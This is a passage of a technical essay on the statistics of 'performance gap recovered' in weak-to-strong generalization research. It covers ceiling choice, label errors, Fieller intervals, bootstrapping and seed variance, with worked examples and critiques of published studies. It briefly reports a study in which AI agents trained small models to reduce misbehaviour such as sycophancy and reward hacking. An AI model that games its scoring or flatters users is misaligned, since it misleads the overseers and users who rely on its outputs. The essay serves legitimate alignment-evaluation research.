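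When C drops by d points and the other two scores stay the same, PGR grows by a factor of D / (D − d). If C drops by 6 points, for example, PGR grows by a factor of 1.43 when D is 20 and by a factor of 2.5 when D is 10.

How far C drops depends on the kind of error and on how long the model trains. Burns and colleagues trained for two passes through the data on the language tasks, five on chess and one on reward modelling. A model trained on a wrong label only once or twice is unlikely to memorise it, but it can still learn a pattern that many wrong labels share.

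### When the errors reach all three scores

In the basic design, errors in the training labels can also lower W and, through the weak labels, S. Let w, s and c be the number of points that W, S and C lose. PGR keeps its clean value if

s = (1 − PGR) × w + PGR × c

so the student's loss has to lie between the other two losses, at a point set by PGR itself. If the student loses less than this, PGR rises, and if it loses more, PGR falls. Here is the same example with different losses:

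| Points lost (W, S, C) | W | S | C | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 70% | 77% | 90% | 0.35 |
| 0, 0, 6 | 70% | 77% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 67% | 74% | 84% | 0.41 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 64% | 71% | 84% | 0.35 |
| 6, 2, 6 | 64% | 75% | 84% | 0.55 |
| 2, 6, 6 | 68% | 71% | 84% | 0.19 |

If the student repeats every extra mistake its supervisor makes, S and W fall by the same amount, and PGR stays the same only if C falls by that amount too. If the student corrects the extra mistakes instead, PGR rises even when W and C fall by the same amount.

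*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives some theoretical idea of when that happens. It treats fine-tuning as learning a simple function on top of a model's fixed internal representations. In its analysis, the student repeats a weak supervisor's error only to the extent that the strong model's main representations can express it, even if the student fits its training labels perfectly. So I expect random errors to reach the student through the weak labels less often than systematic ones, though I would not count on an exact offset.

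There is no offset if the weak supervisor didn't train on the reference labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used ready-made chat models as weak supervisors in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, so errors in the benchmark's training labels could lower C without affecting W or S.

### Three kinds of ceiling

A study can take C from a model trained on reference labels, from a human expert, or from a fixed value of 100%. Label errors affect them differently:

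| Ceiling | Errors in the training labels | Random errors in the test labels | Meaning of a student above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Can lower C | Cancel | The student beat one particular training run |
| Independent expert | Do not affect C | Cancel | The assisted non-expert beat the expert |
| Fixed 100% | Do not affect C | Lower the ratio | Cannot happen |

The trained model is the natural choice for weak-to-strong studies because it shares the student's starting point. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) describes its score as the upper bound of the strong model's capabilities, but that score also depends on the training method. Burns and colleagues compared two ways of using the same reference labels on a subset of their language tasks. Full fine-tuning gave an average accuracy of 82%, while a linear probe, a simple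 classifier trained on the fixed model's internal activations, gave 72%. For a weak supervisor at 60% and a student at 70%, the PGR would be 0.45 with the fine-tuned ceiling and 0.83 with the linear-probe ceiling.

Xue and colleagues also measure the average squared difference between the trained ceiling's predictions and the student's. This requires no test labels, so errors in those labels can't affect it. But it uses the ceiling's predictions as the correct answers, so a student that corrects one of the ceiling's mistakes scores worse.

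A human expert can serve as the ceiling in sandwiching studies, where nobody may have trained a ceiling model. The expert should not be the person who wrote the key. Suppose the person who wrote a yes/no key was right on 90% of items. If asked again, that person would probably give nearly the same answers and score close to 100%. A second expert who is equally accurate but makes independent mistakes would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If a non-expert is right 70% of the time alone and 80% with assistance, the measured scores are 66% and 74%. Using the second expert's score as the ceiling gives the correct PGR of 8 / 16, or 0.50, while using the key writer's score gives 8 / 34, or 0.24.

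A fixed ceiling of 100% needs no expert and no third training run. However, it treats everything the strong model can't do as a failure of supervision, and random errors in the test labels no longer cancel. If W is 70% and S is 80%, the true ratio is 10 / 30, or 0.33. With 10% random errors in a two-class test, the scores become 66% and 74%, and the ratio falls to 8 / 34, or 0.24. The errors shrink the distance between W and S, but they don't move the ceiling down to where a perfect system would now score. In general,

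measured ratio = (1 − 2e) × (S − W) / [(1 − 2e) × (1 − W) + e]

where W and S are true accuracies. The extra e in the denominator does more damage when the weak score is high. At a true W of 90% and S of 95%, the same 10% of errors turns a ratio of 0.50 into 0.22.

If the errors are random and their rate e is known, setting the ceiling at 1 − e corrects the score. In the first example, the score is then 8 / 24, which is 0.33 again.

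### A current measure with a fixed ceiling

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported how much "safety headroom" AI agents had closed. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. For each benchmark the measure is

(score after training − score before training) / (1 − score before training)

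This score has the same form as PGR, with a ceiling of 100%, but it isn't PGR because there is no weak supervisor. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so it falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The share of the headroom that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

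The formula for random label errors applies only to benchmarks that have an answer key. Chen and colleagues grade some benchmarks with fixed rules, either matching answers or comparing the probabilities a model gives them. For others, they use a language model to grade free-form answers, or they grade the transcript of a longer interaction. In these cases the grader's mistakes take the place of wrong labels, so a perfectly safe model would score only as high as the share of safe answers that the grader passes.

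Suppose a grader passes 95% of safe answers and fails 95% of unsafe ones. A method that raises a model from 50% safe answers to 90% closes 0.80 of the headroom to 100%. The measured scores would be 50% and 86%, however, which gives 0.72. One of the benchmarks uses a trained detector to find claims that a source document doesn't support, and the untrained model scored 0.577 on it. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of faithful answers, a model that made no unsupported claims would score 0.95 and appear to close only 0.373 / 0.423, or 88%, of the headroom.

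Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses and checked that the reference labels were correct. This would catch a benchmark with many wrong labels, but if 5% were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors 28% of the time. The researchers also required every starting score to be below 0.9. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a model that started at 0.9 and became perfect would score 0.95, closing only half of the measured gap to 1.0.

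These errors make the percentages less reliable as absolute amounts than as a way to compare methods. On a given benchmark, random label errors multiply every method's ratio by the same factor, so they don't change the methods' expected order, even after taking the geometric mean. The same holds for a grader equally accurate on every method's outputs.

Chen and colleagues report one result that allows a comparison with another ceiling. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. If both percentages are on the same linear scale, using the released model as the ceiling would raise Sonnet 5's score from 0.65 to about 0.90. The released model is a doubtful ceiling, though, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit and Anthropic's own training presumably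 had broader aims.

### A weak model that beat the ceiling

Guo and Yang used Mistral-7B to supervise Llama 3 8B, a slightly larger model from a different family. The weak supervisor scored higher than the ceiling on two of their four datasets, HellaSwag and part of ETHICS, and they marked PGR as invalid for both. The HellaSwag task is to choose how an everyday situation continues, and the ETHICS task is to judge whether someone's behaviour was acceptable.

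| | HellaSwag | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B as weak supervisor | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3 8B as ceiling | 89.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 8B as student, basic method | 86.6% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3 8B as student, filtered weak labels | 90.0% | 85.9% |
| Mistral-7B as ceiling in another pairing | 90.2% | 89.8% |

They were right not to calculate it. On HellaSwag the formula would give the basic student −2.8 / −0.3, or 9.3, and the better student 0.6 / −0.3, or −2. (If W and C had been exactly equal, there would have been no ratio at all.)

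Chance could explain the 0.3-point difference on HellaSwag, which is 15 questions out of 5,000. It is a poor explanation for the 2.9-point difference on ETHICS unless the test had fewer than about 1,000 items. Neither too little data nor label errors explains the result by itself, because Mistral-7B, when used as a ceiling, trained on the same questions and reference labels as Llama 3 8B and did better on both datasets.

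This leaves two likely explanations. Mistral-7B may have been the stronger model on these tasks, or the training settings, which were the same for every model, may have suited Llama 3 8B badly. Unsuitable settings would also help explain why Llama 3 8B fell to 66.9% on ETHICS after learning from a supervisor with 89.4% accuracy. It is still possible that the same label errors misled one model more than the other.

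The student that beat both models on HellaSwag had an advantage over the ceiling. Guo and Yang gave the weak supervisor each question several times with the answer options in a different order each time, kept the questions it answered most consistently, and trained the student on all the versions. When they cut the student's training set to the original size, its accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 87.4%, below the ceiling. A ceiling model trained on the same reorderings might also have scored higher.

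### Students that beat the ceiling

Shi and colleagues report PGRs above 1 in three of four settings. They sampled ten answers to each mathematics problem from the weak model, took the most common answer, and kept the problems on which enough of the ten agreed. They then trained a strong model on these problems, used it to answer the discarded ones, filtered those answers in the same way, and trained the original strong model again on the combined set.

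W and C in this table follow from the accuracies and PGRs that they print:

| Models and test | W | C | Best two-stage student | PGR | Student minus ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 80.4% | 81.5% | 1.21 | 15 of 1,319 problems |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 1.21 | 10 of 500 problems |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 0.90 | −36 of 1,319 problems |
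| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 1.27 | 11 of 500 problems |

(One printed figure does not fit. For Llama 3 on MATH, the basic student's accuracy appears as 18.2%, but its PGR of 36.17% implies 27.2%.)

The three excesses are small enough to be due to chance. With 500 problems, the standard error of a single score is about 2 points at these accuracies, and the students are ahead by 2.0 and 2.2 points. The students were also the best over several filtering thresholds, which favored them. Three excesses out of four are slightly harder to attribute to chance, and a third round of training raised DeepSeek's PGR on MATH to 1.34.

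If the excesses are real, I think the most likely reason is that W underestimates the quality of the supervision. W is the weak model's accuracy when it answers once, but the student learned from the majority of ten answers on problems where the weak model was consistent. An extensively trained chat model also wrote the reasoning that came with those answers, and a strong model may learn more from such reasoning than from the benchmark's reference solutions. Wrong or badly written reference solutions could also lower the ceiling, and we can't distinguish these explanations using the published scores.

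### Larger models that score lower

Burns and colleagues mention some language datasets on which larger models were less accurate, even when trained on reference labels. On such a dataset, a larger model is a worse ceiling than a smaller one and may score below the weak supervisor.

Label errors could produce this pattern. If small models share a misconception with the annotators and large ones don't, the large ones lose credit for correct answers. Reversing the trend would take many such items, because the larger model should do better on the rest. The training could also be the cause, since the researchers tuned their methods' settings using only smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets. Other possible causes are too little data in a small dataset or chance in a small test, and larger models may really be worse at some tasks. The plots identify datasets by number instead of name, so outsiders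 can't check the affected ones against known label errors.

### Choosing when to stop training

The ceiling and the student's score also depend on when training stops. Burns and colleagues raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks by using the test's reference labels to decide when to stop training the student, but they caution that the best accuracies "may slightly overstate accuracy, due to noisy evaluations".

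That caveat matters more for the 5 points than for the 15. If the gap between W and C is 20 points of accuracy, 5 points of PGR is one point of accuracy, which a lucky checkpoint could produce. Some evidence from the language tasks suggests that luck played a minor part. For supervisors much weaker than their students, stopping on reference labels rather than weak labels raised PGR by 15 points with basic training, but by only about 5 when the training rewarded the student's confidence in its own answers. Lucky checkpoints should have helped both training methods about equally, so the larger benefit with basic training probably came from stopping before the student learned its supervisor's mistakes.

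A ceiling model trained on flawed reference labels may also peak early and then get worse. If researchers take the student's best checkpoint and the ceiling's last one, they lower the ceiling relative to the student. Both runs should use the same kind of stopping rule, based on held-out data outside the test set.

### Checks to run on a ceiling

The most direct check is to correct the training labels, retrain the ceiling with the same settings, and score both versions on a corrected test. If the new ceiling scores clearly higher, label errors were lowering the old one's score. Correcting doubtful labels is better than dropping them. Shi and colleagues found that stricter filtering made the remaining answers more accurate but lowered the average difficulty of the problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale and the share of counting and probability problems from 10.79% to 4.31%. A ceiling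 trained on such a set could get worse because the set has fewer hard problems.

For the ratio to describe an experiment without label errors, the weak supervisor's half of the data needs the same correction, followed by new weak labels and a new student. If only the ceiling's half is corrected, the ratio measures how much of the attainable performance this particular supervisor elicited. Either ratio can be useful as long as its author says which one it is.

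If correcting every label costs too much, researchers can estimate the clean ceiling by adding errors. Suppose 10% of the existing labels have random errors and C is 84%. If they flip more labels to raise the error rate to 15% and then 20%, and C falls to 82.5% and then 81%, extending a straight line back to zero errors gives a clean ceiling of about 87%. This only works if the original errors behave like the added ones, which systematic errors don't.

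To check whether the ceiling model had enough data, researchers can train it on a quarter, half and all of its examples, then add the half that the weak supervisor used. If accuracy is still rising, more data would give a higher ceiling. Random label errors can also produce a rising curve, because a larger sample helps the model average them out, so the curve is easier to interpret with corrected labels. A low, flat curve points towards systematic label errors, poor training settings or a limit of the model. Repeating the largest run with other learning rates and random seeds helps distinguish these causes. If C varies by 3 points between runs, a student's 2-point lead over it is weak evidence that the student is better.

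The ceiling model should get everything a new method gives the student except the weak labels. In their reward modelling experiments, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to generate the chatbot replies, without showing it which ones people preferred. This step also improved models trained on reference labels, so they included it in the ceiling run. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, and the higher ceiling can't explain that increase.

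A final check is to compare the ceiling with the score of the same strong model when it is only prompted. Burns and colleagues tried this on seven language tasks, with no examples and with five examples that carried reference labels. Prompting did poorly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, prompting with five examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. If the prompted model scores higher than the fine-tuned one, its score is the better C. The comparison should use corrected test labels, because the fine-tuned model may be ahead only on items where it has learned mistakes in the answer key. Prompting may also look unusually good on old public benchmarks, since the model may have been trained on similar questions. When the developer has released its own tuned version of the strong model, as Meta has for the Llama 3 70B model that Shi and colleagues trained, scoring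 that version requires no further training and may reveal a higher ceiling.

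## Checking that the gap is large enough to divide by

Even with a sound ceiling and label errors that cancel, PGR can be worthless if the gap is small. The three scores come from a finite test, so each is off by a little, and dividing by a small gap magnifies these errors. On 1,000 test items, a PGR of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.61 when the gap is 20 points. When the gap is 3 points, the interval is about −0.51 to 1.40. (As before, the worked examples are invented.)

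### How an error in each score moves the ratio

If one score is slightly off and the other two are right, the change in PGR is the error multiplied by

- 1 / D for the student score S
- −PGR / D for the ceiling score C
- −(1 − PGR) / D for the weak score W

At a PGR of 0.50, a score that is one point too high has these effects:

| Gap | S too high | C too high | W too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | +0.05 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
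| 10 points | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 3 points | +0.33 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The three multipliers add up to zero, so an error that raises or lowers all three scores by the same amount does not change the performance gap recovered. Errors in C matter little if the student recovered almost none of the gap, and errors in W matter little if it recovered almost all of it.

W is in both the numerator and the denominator, so an error in the weak score changes both. Suppose the true scores are 80%, 81.5% and 83%, which give a PGR of 0.5. If the weak supervisor's measured score is 79%, the gain becomes 2.5 points, the gap 4 points and PGR 0.63. If it is 81%, the gain becomes 0.5 points, the gap 2 points and PGR 0.25. The multiplier gives a change of 0.17 in either case, but it is accurate only for errors much smaller than the gap.

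Researchers often compare several students against the same weak score, so an error in that score moves all of their PGRs in the same direction. Such errors can also create a false trend. As long as PGR is below 1, a W that is too low raises both the gap and PGR, so wide gaps will seem to go with good recovery even if the two are unrelated. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide for psychologists, repeats a century-old warning about spurious correlations of this kind.

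### The variance of the ratio

Putting the three multipliers together gives an approximate variance:

Var(PGR) ≈ Var(S − (1 − PGR) × W − PGR × C) / D²

The three scores come from the same test items, so their errors are correlated, and the disagreement groups take care of this. Let g_W, g_S and g_C be the shares of items on which only the weak supervisor, only the student or only the ceiling differs from the other two. For a two-class test with n items, the formula becomes

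Var(PGR) ≈ [(1 − PGR)² × g_W + g_S + PGR² × g_C] / (n × D²)

Items on which all three systems agree drop out here too. For the 3-point gap, if the groups contain about 8%, 4% and 7% of the items, the bracket is 0.0775 and the standard error of PGR is 0.29. For the 20-point gap, if the groups contain 15%, 5% and 15%, the bracket is 0.125 and the standard error is 0.056. The larger gap gives a far more precise ratio despite the greater disagreement.

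The three accuracies alone aren't enough to calculate this, because they don't show how often the systems disagree. Treating the scores in the 3-point example as independent would give a standard error of 0.50 instead of 0.29.

The formula fails when the gap could plausibly be zero. Franz explains that a ratio with a normally distributed denominator has neither a mean nor a variance, because denominators close to zero can make the ratio arbitrarily large. In the extreme case, where the numerator and denominator are independent and both centred on zero, the average of a thousand ratios is no more reliable than a single one. Test scores are based on whole numbers of correct items, so the measured gap can also be exactly zero.

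### How much larger the test must be when labels are wrong

In a two-class task, random label errors leave the expected PGR unchanged but shrink the gap by a factor of 1 − 2e. They don't change what the systems answered, so the disagreement groups keep their sizes and the bracket in the variance formula stays the same. The standard error of PGR therefore grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e), and only a larger test can bring it back down:

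| Random label errors | Share of the gap that remains | Test size needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 15% | 0.70 | 2.0 times |
| 25% | 0.50 | 4.0 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times |

The last column is 1 / (1 − 2e)². For a margin of about ±0.10 around a PGR of 0.50, the 20-point example needs 1,200 items with clean labels and about 1,900 with 10% errors. The 3-point example needs 33,000 items with clean labels and 52,000 with 10% errors.

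Poorly measured outcomes cause the same problem in clinical trials. In simulations for *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, the share of trials that missed a real effect rose from 0.2% when the measurement captured 80% of the variation in the true outcome to 31.6% when it captured only 20%.

A larger test set reduces only the sampling error. If the ceiling model has learned the annotators' mistakes, PGR will still converge to the wrong value.

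### Fieller's interval, step by step

The usual interval for an estimate is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the 3-point example, that gives −0.08 to 1.08, which is too narrow. *A statistical measure for the skewness of X chromosome inactivation* gives part of the reason, which is that this interval is symmetric around the estimate, while the uncertainty in a ratio is usually skewed.

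The statistician E. C. Fieller solved the problem by avoiding the division. If the true PGR is r, then the true value of N − r × D is zero. This quantity is a difference between ordinary averages, so it has a well-behaved standard error. The procedure is:

1. Choose a candidate value r.
2. Calculate N − r × D from the measured scores.
3. Calculate its standard error. For a two-class test, this is the square root of [(1 − r)² × g_W + g_S + r² × g_C − (N − r × D)²] / n.
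4. Keep r if N − r × D is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, and reject it otherwise.
5. Repeat for every possible r. The values that survive are the 95% confidence set.

Take r = 1 in the 3-point example, the claim that the student truly matches the ceiling. N − D is 1.5 − 3, or −1.5 points, and its standard error is 1.05 points. The distance from zero is 1.4 standard errors, so the data don't rule the claim out. Here are the distances for other candidates, with clean labels and with 15% random errors:

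| Candidate PGR | Distance from zero, clean labels | Distance from zero, 15% errors |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Extremely large | 2.5 | 1.7 |

With clean labels, the test rejects PGR values of −1 and 2, and the exact limits of the range it does not reject are −0.51 and 1.40. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical study of weak-to-strong generalization, observes that PGR usually falls between 0 and 1. In the 3-point example, the test therefore cannot rule out any value in the usual range.

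With 15% errors, every candidate survives the test and the interval is unbounded. The last row of the table shows why. When r is huge, N is negligible beside r × D, so the distance from zero is the gap divided by its standard error. The errors reduce the gap from 3 points to 2.1 but leave its standard error at about 1.2 points, so this distance falls from 2.5 to 1.7. When the distance is below 1.96, arbitrarily large values of PGR survive. The sign of the gap is also uncertain, so very large negative values survive too.

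For the 20-point example, the limits are 0.39 and 0.61 with clean labels, the same as the variance formula gives. With 15% errors, they widen to 0.34 and 0.66.

Nobody has to try every candidate. The limits are the two solutions for r of

(D² − t² × v_D) × r² − 2 × (N × D − t² × v_ND) × r + (N² − t² × v_N) = 0

where t is 1.96 and

- v_N = (g_W + g_S − N²) / n is the variance of the gain
- v_D = (g_W + g_C − D²) / n is the variance of the gap
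- v_ND = (g_W − N × D) / n is their covariance

All scores and shares are entered as fractions, so 3 percentage points is 0.03. If the first bracket is positive, the confidence set lies between the two solutions. Otherwise, the gap is not significantly different from zero and the set is unbounded.

An unbounded confidence set can still exclude some values. Suppose the disagreement groups are again 8%, 4% and 7%, but the student gains 3 points and the gap is 2 points, for a PGR of 1.50. The gap is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, while the gain is 2.7. The confidence set excludes only the values between −4.0 and 0.63. The student is very probably better than its supervisor, but the ceiling could be above or below the supervisor.

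von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show how to see all of this in a drawing. Plot the gap on the horizontal axis and the gain on the vertical axis, and draw an ellipse around the measured point to represent the uncertainty. Then draw the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. Their slopes are the limits of the interval. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, the gap could be zero and the set is unbounded. If the ellipse contains the origin, both the gain and the gap could be zero, and 0 / 0 could be anything.

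### Resampling the test items

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. For PGR, each round draws 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 test items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the ratio. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. This works for any number of classes and for scores other than accuracy, where the formula with disagreement groups doesn't apply.

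Each draw must keep the three systems' results on an item together. Resampling each system separately would ignore the pairing and give the standard error of 0.50 mentioned above instead of 0.29. If a study turned each multiple-choice question into two yes/no items, it should also resample whole questions, because one wrong key can affect both items.

When the gap is large, the bootstrap and Fieller's method agree closely. Both depend on how often N − r × D could have had the opposite sign. They start to differ once some resamples have a gap of zero or less. In the 3-point example, about 0.7% of resamples do, and the bootstrap interval should be slightly narrower than Fieller's. With 15% label errors, about 4% do, and the bootstrap will still give two finite limits even though the data don't support any.

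Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method that always gives a bounded interval can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. In the one published study for which Franz could compare most of the methods, one ratio had a denominator only just significantly different from zero. The Fieller interval for that ratio had an upper limit of 498, while every other method compared put the limit below 10.

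A simple precaution is to count the bootstrap resamples in which the gap is zero or negative. If they make up more than about 2.5% of the total, the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, Fieller's 95% interval is unbounded, and the limits of the bootstrap interval have little meaning.

Two other bootstraps avoid the problem:

- Hwang's version resamples the test statistic from Fieller's method instead of the ratio. For each resample it calculates N − r × D divided by its standard error, with r fixed at the original estimate. The spread of these values replaces the 1.96, and the rest of Fieller's procedure is unchanged. In Franz's simulations, it did as well as Fieller's method when the sample was large enough, and it has an advantage when the data are skewed.
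- von Luxburg and Franz's version bootstraps separate intervals for the gain and the gap, each at 97.5% confidence, and combines them into an interval for the ratio with at least 95% confidence. It is safe but wasteful. In the 20-point example, this construction gives 0.29 to 0.80 instead of 0.39 to 0.61, because it ignores the fact that the gain and the gap share a weak score.

Readers can use the second construction on a paper that prints intervals for the gain and the gap but no item-level results.

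### Variation between training runs

Resampling items shows how PGR might change if the same three models were tested on different items. It doesn't show how PGR might change if the models were retrained with a different random seed. Researchers usually measure this variation by repeating the experiment, and the ± in a weak-to-strong paper is often the standard deviation across a few runs.

That figure depends on which models' variation it includes. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used five weak models of about one billion parameters, singly and in groups, to supervise models of about seven billion. They tested them on two sets of yes/no questions and on slot filling (extracting details such as a restaurant's name from a spoken request). They ran each weak-to-strong experiment with three seeds and reported a ± for the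 students, but not for the weak models or the ceilings.

The ± reported on PGR treats W and C as exact. With Pythia-1.4B as the weak model on SciQ, a set of science questions, W is 0.685 and C is 0.898, a gap of 0.213. The student's accuracy is 0.793 ± 0.009 and its PGR is 0.507 ± 0.042, where 0.042 is 0.009 divided by the gap. The same holds, within rounding, for 24 of the 26 results with a single weak model. In the other two, both with GPT2-Large on SciQ, the printed ± on PGR is slightly smaller than the division gives. For a student with five weak models, one table also lists PGR for each seed, and those values all follow from the same W and C.

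Franz calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it. With a gap as wide as Pythia's, the method understates the error moderately. If W and C also varied independently by 0.009, the ± on PGR would be 0.052 instead of 0.042. The understatement gets worse when researchers average the students. Averaging three runs reduces the seed error in S, but W and C still come from one run each. Under the same assumption, the standard error of the average PGR would be 0.039, while the students' variation alone would give 0.024.

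Ceiling scores can vary widely. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) calculates a similar ratio for AI agents that work in stages, with the fault-free score as the ceiling. The ceiling for Llama-3.1-8B changed by up to 39 of 120 items across settings, and the paper's argument against a fixed denominator is based on this change.

Variation in students' scores alone can make the ratio useless. In slot filling, the gap for the weak model OPT-1.3B is only 8.3 points. Its student scored 0.660 ± 0.059 on the task's accuracy measure, which makes PGR −0.066 ± 0.715. That range is compatible with a student that scores well below its supervisor and with one that recovers more than half the gap.

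The ± in these tables also leaves out the test's sampling error, because every seed used the same test items. With SciQ's 1,000 test items, that error is about 1.3 points for the Pythia student's accuracy, which is more than the 0.9-point variation between seeds.

To include every source of variation, researchers can repeat the whole experiment, training a new weak supervisor, a new student on its labels and a new ceiling each time. Repeating each part separately would miss the link between supervisor and student, since a better supervisor may produce a better student. The seed variance of the average is then added to the variance from the test items. With only three repeats, the multiplier for a 95% interval on the seed part is 4.30 instead of 1.96, because three values give a poor estimate of the spread.

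Researchers should average W, S and C across the repeats, then divide once. Suppose three repeats each have a gain of 1.5 points, with gaps of 5, 3 and 1 points. The separate PGRs are 0.30, 0.50 and 1.50, which average 0.77, but the average gain divided by the average gap is 0.50. In Franz's simulations, averaging the individual ratios gave biased results even when the average denominator was clearly different from zero, and larger samples made the coverage worse.

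### How many standard errors are enough

Medical statisticians met the same problem decades ago. Trials often can't wait for the outcome that matters, such as disability years later, so they measure an earlier stand-in, called a surrogate endpoint. In 1992, Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* describes the calculation, which uses two regressions of the final outcome, one with the treatment alone and one with the treatment and the surrogate. The "proportion of treatment effect explained" is one minus the ratio of the treatment's coefficient in the second regression to its coefficient in the first.

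*Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* writes a later version of the measure as 1 − Δ_S / Δ, where Δ is the whole treatment effect and Δ_S is what remains after accounting for the surrogate. PGR has the same form:

PGR = 1 − (C − S) / (C − W)

The gap corresponds to the treatment effect in the medical measure, and the part of the gap that the student failed to close corresponds to the remainder. The performance-gap-recovered score therefore shares the medical measure's weaknesses. The medical measure is undefined when the treatment has no effect, and it can exceed 1. According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, its confidence intervals are wide unless the treatment effect is more than four times its standard error.

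Franz's threshold is lower. If the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its value, the ordinary variance formula and the standard bootstrap are acceptable alternatives to Fieller's method. That rule concerns whether an interval is honest, and an honest interval can still be too wide to be useful. Here is the 3-point example on tests of different sizes:

| Gap in standard errors | Items needed, clean labels | Items needed, 15% random errors | 95% interval for a PGR of 0.50 |
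|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 640 | 1,300 | On the edge of unbounded |
| 3 | 1,500 | 3,100 | −0.15 to 1.10 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5,400 | 0.08 to 0.89 |
| 8 | 10,600 | 21,700 | 0.32 to 0.68 |

When the gap is four standard errors wide, the interval excludes 0 and 1 but few values between them. Distinguishing a PGR of 0.40 from one of 0.60 requires a gap that is much larger relative to its standard error. These intervals apply to a single ratio. If two methods have the same W and C, a reader who only wants to know which is better can compare their student scores without using the gap.

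Researchers can calculate the standard error of the gap using only a count of the items on which the weak supervisor and the ceiling get different results. For a two-class test, it is the square root of (g_W + g_C − D²) / n. They can run this check before training a student, because it doesn't use the student's results.

Running this check early also avoids overstating the confidence level of reported intervals. Franz points out that if researchers report PGR only when its interval is bounded, the true confidence level can be far below 95%. Leaving out tasks with small gaps has the same effect if researchers choose those tasks using the same test results.

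### A paper that gave up on the ratio

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, trained Llama 2 70B on solutions to mathematics problems written by three smaller models. They report PGR in an appendix, but say that its variations across weak models give no "meaningful insights" and use test accuracy in the main text. They don't blame the size of the gap, though on the harder of their two benchmarks, MATH, it explains a lot. W, C and the gaps in this table follow from their printed accuracies and PGRs:

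| Weak supervisor | W | C | Gap, out of 500 problems | PGR, basic student | Change in PGR per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.4% | 17.8% | 67 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Gemma 2B | 11.6% | 17.8% | 31 | −0.26 | 0.032 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.6% | 17.8% | 21 | 0.19 | 0.048 |

The three basic students solved 7 more, 8 fewer and 4 more problems than their supervisor. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but expressed as PGRs they look like three distinct findings.

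Whether Mistral's gap passes even the lowest threshold depends on how many problems Mistral and the ceiling both solved, which the paper doesn't report. Mistral solved 68 problems and the ceiling solved 89. The gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors only if at least 21 problems were solved by both, which is likely. It exceeds three standard errors only if at least 54 were, which is far from certain.

An inconsistency in the paper shows how much a small change in accuracy can change the PGR. For the best students from the first stage of the improved method, the reported PGRs imply an accuracy of 15.6% with Gemma as supervisor and 14.8% with Mistral, but an appendix table swaps these two accuracies. They differ by only four problems. The PGRs are 0.65 for Gemma and 0.29 for Mistral with the implied accuracies, and 0.52 and 0.48 with those in the table. A reader would conclude from the first pair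 that Gemma was by far the better supervisor to learn from, and from the second that the choice of supervisor made almost no difference.

Small gaps can't be the whole explanation, though. On the easier benchmark, GSM8K, the gaps were 12 to 47 points on 1,319 problems. The basic students' PGRs still ranged from 0.08 to 0.22, and the improved students' from 0.71 to 0.79. These ratios are precise enough to show that the improved method recovered far more of the gap, whichever model was the supervisor.

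Switching to accuracy was sensible for MATH because the gain S − W involves no division, so its interval is always finite. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) takes the same approach to trading models whose results look better on past data than on later data. The ratio of the two results became unstable as the later result approached zero, but the difference did not, so the paper uses the difference as its main measure and keeps the ratio for rankings within a study.

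## Finding and correcting the labels that decide the ratio

Researchers who suspect errors in their test labels don't have to recheck the whole test. PGR depends only on the items where the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling disagree. Take an invented two-class test with 1,000 items, on 280 of which the systems disagree:

| System that differs | Items | Labels that match it | Labels that match the other two | Net count |
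|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 120 | 30 | 90 | x_W = 60 |
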